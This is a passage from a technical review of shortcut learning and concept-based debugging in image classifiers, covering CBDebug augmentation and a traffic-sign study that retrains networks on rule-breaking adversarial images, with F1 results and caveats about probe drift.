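Augmentation could supply the missing combinations by blending bamboo into photographs of waterbirds. But CBDebug uses the weights to select which images to alter, and with these weights it would alter every waterbird image and no landbird images. Traces of the blending would then appear only in waterbird images, so the model could learn to recognise the blending instead of the bird. Altering both classes at the same rate would avoid this. Enouen and Galhotra did not test data with missing groups.

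### Retraining on images that break a rule

All the results for CBDebug above come from the researchers who designed it. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that altered images can remove a shortcut. They studied traffic signs using ordinary networks, not concept-based models, and trained linear probes to detect concepts such as "octagonal" and "red" from each network's internal values. To stop the probes from using one concept to predict another, the researchers trained them mainly on generated signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

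The researchers then wrote rules, such as "a sign is a stop sign if and only if it is octagonal, is red, and shows the stop symbol". For each training image, they searched for small pixel changes that would make the network's outputs break a rule. For instance, the probes might detect all three concepts while the network no longer predicted "stop sign". They retrained the networks on equal numbers of original and altered images.

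They planted a shortcut by adding a 5-by-5-pixel rectangle to the left side of each sign, with a different colour for each class. They then compared three kinds of altered image, designed to do different things: make the label wrong, as in standard adversarial training; break the rules; or, as a control, make the outputs follow the rules more closely. The table gives average F1 scores over five runs on the original test images, where the rectangles apparently no longer revealed the class.

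| Network | Before retraining | Wrong label | Rule broken | Rule followed (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Four of the five networks had relied heavily on the rectangle, and retraining corrected this. Nearly all of the improvement came from standard adversarial training, which uses no concepts. For the vision transformer, standard training of this kind accounts for 0.794 of the total gain of 0.807. The extra gain from breaking the rules is clearest for that network, while for ResNet-8 it is smaller than the variation between runs.

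The shortcut in this experiment was also easy to disrupt. The researchers allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is probably enough to make one class's colour look like another's. Dankworth and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for more realistic shortcuts. A shortcut based on the background, for example, might be harder to disrupt this way, because small changes to pixels would not turn a forest into a lake.

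They also caution against judging a model by how often it follows the rules. A rule such as "if the sign is octagonal, red and shows the stop symbol, it is a stop sign" holds automatically whenever the probes fail to detect one of those concepts. A network that used only the coloured rectangle could therefore follow the rules almost perfectly.

Retraining also changed what the probes measured. The researchers kept the probes fixed while they retrained the networks, and many became much less accurate. In VGG-16, rule-breaking retraining on the biased data lowered the F1 score of the stop-symbol probe from 0.977 to 0.021, even though the network's classification of signs improved. The inference layer of a concept-based model depends on concept scores, so anyone who retrains the encoder has to check again what each score measures. For example, after CBDebug retrains PIP-Net, a prototype that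 a student approved earlier may represent something else.
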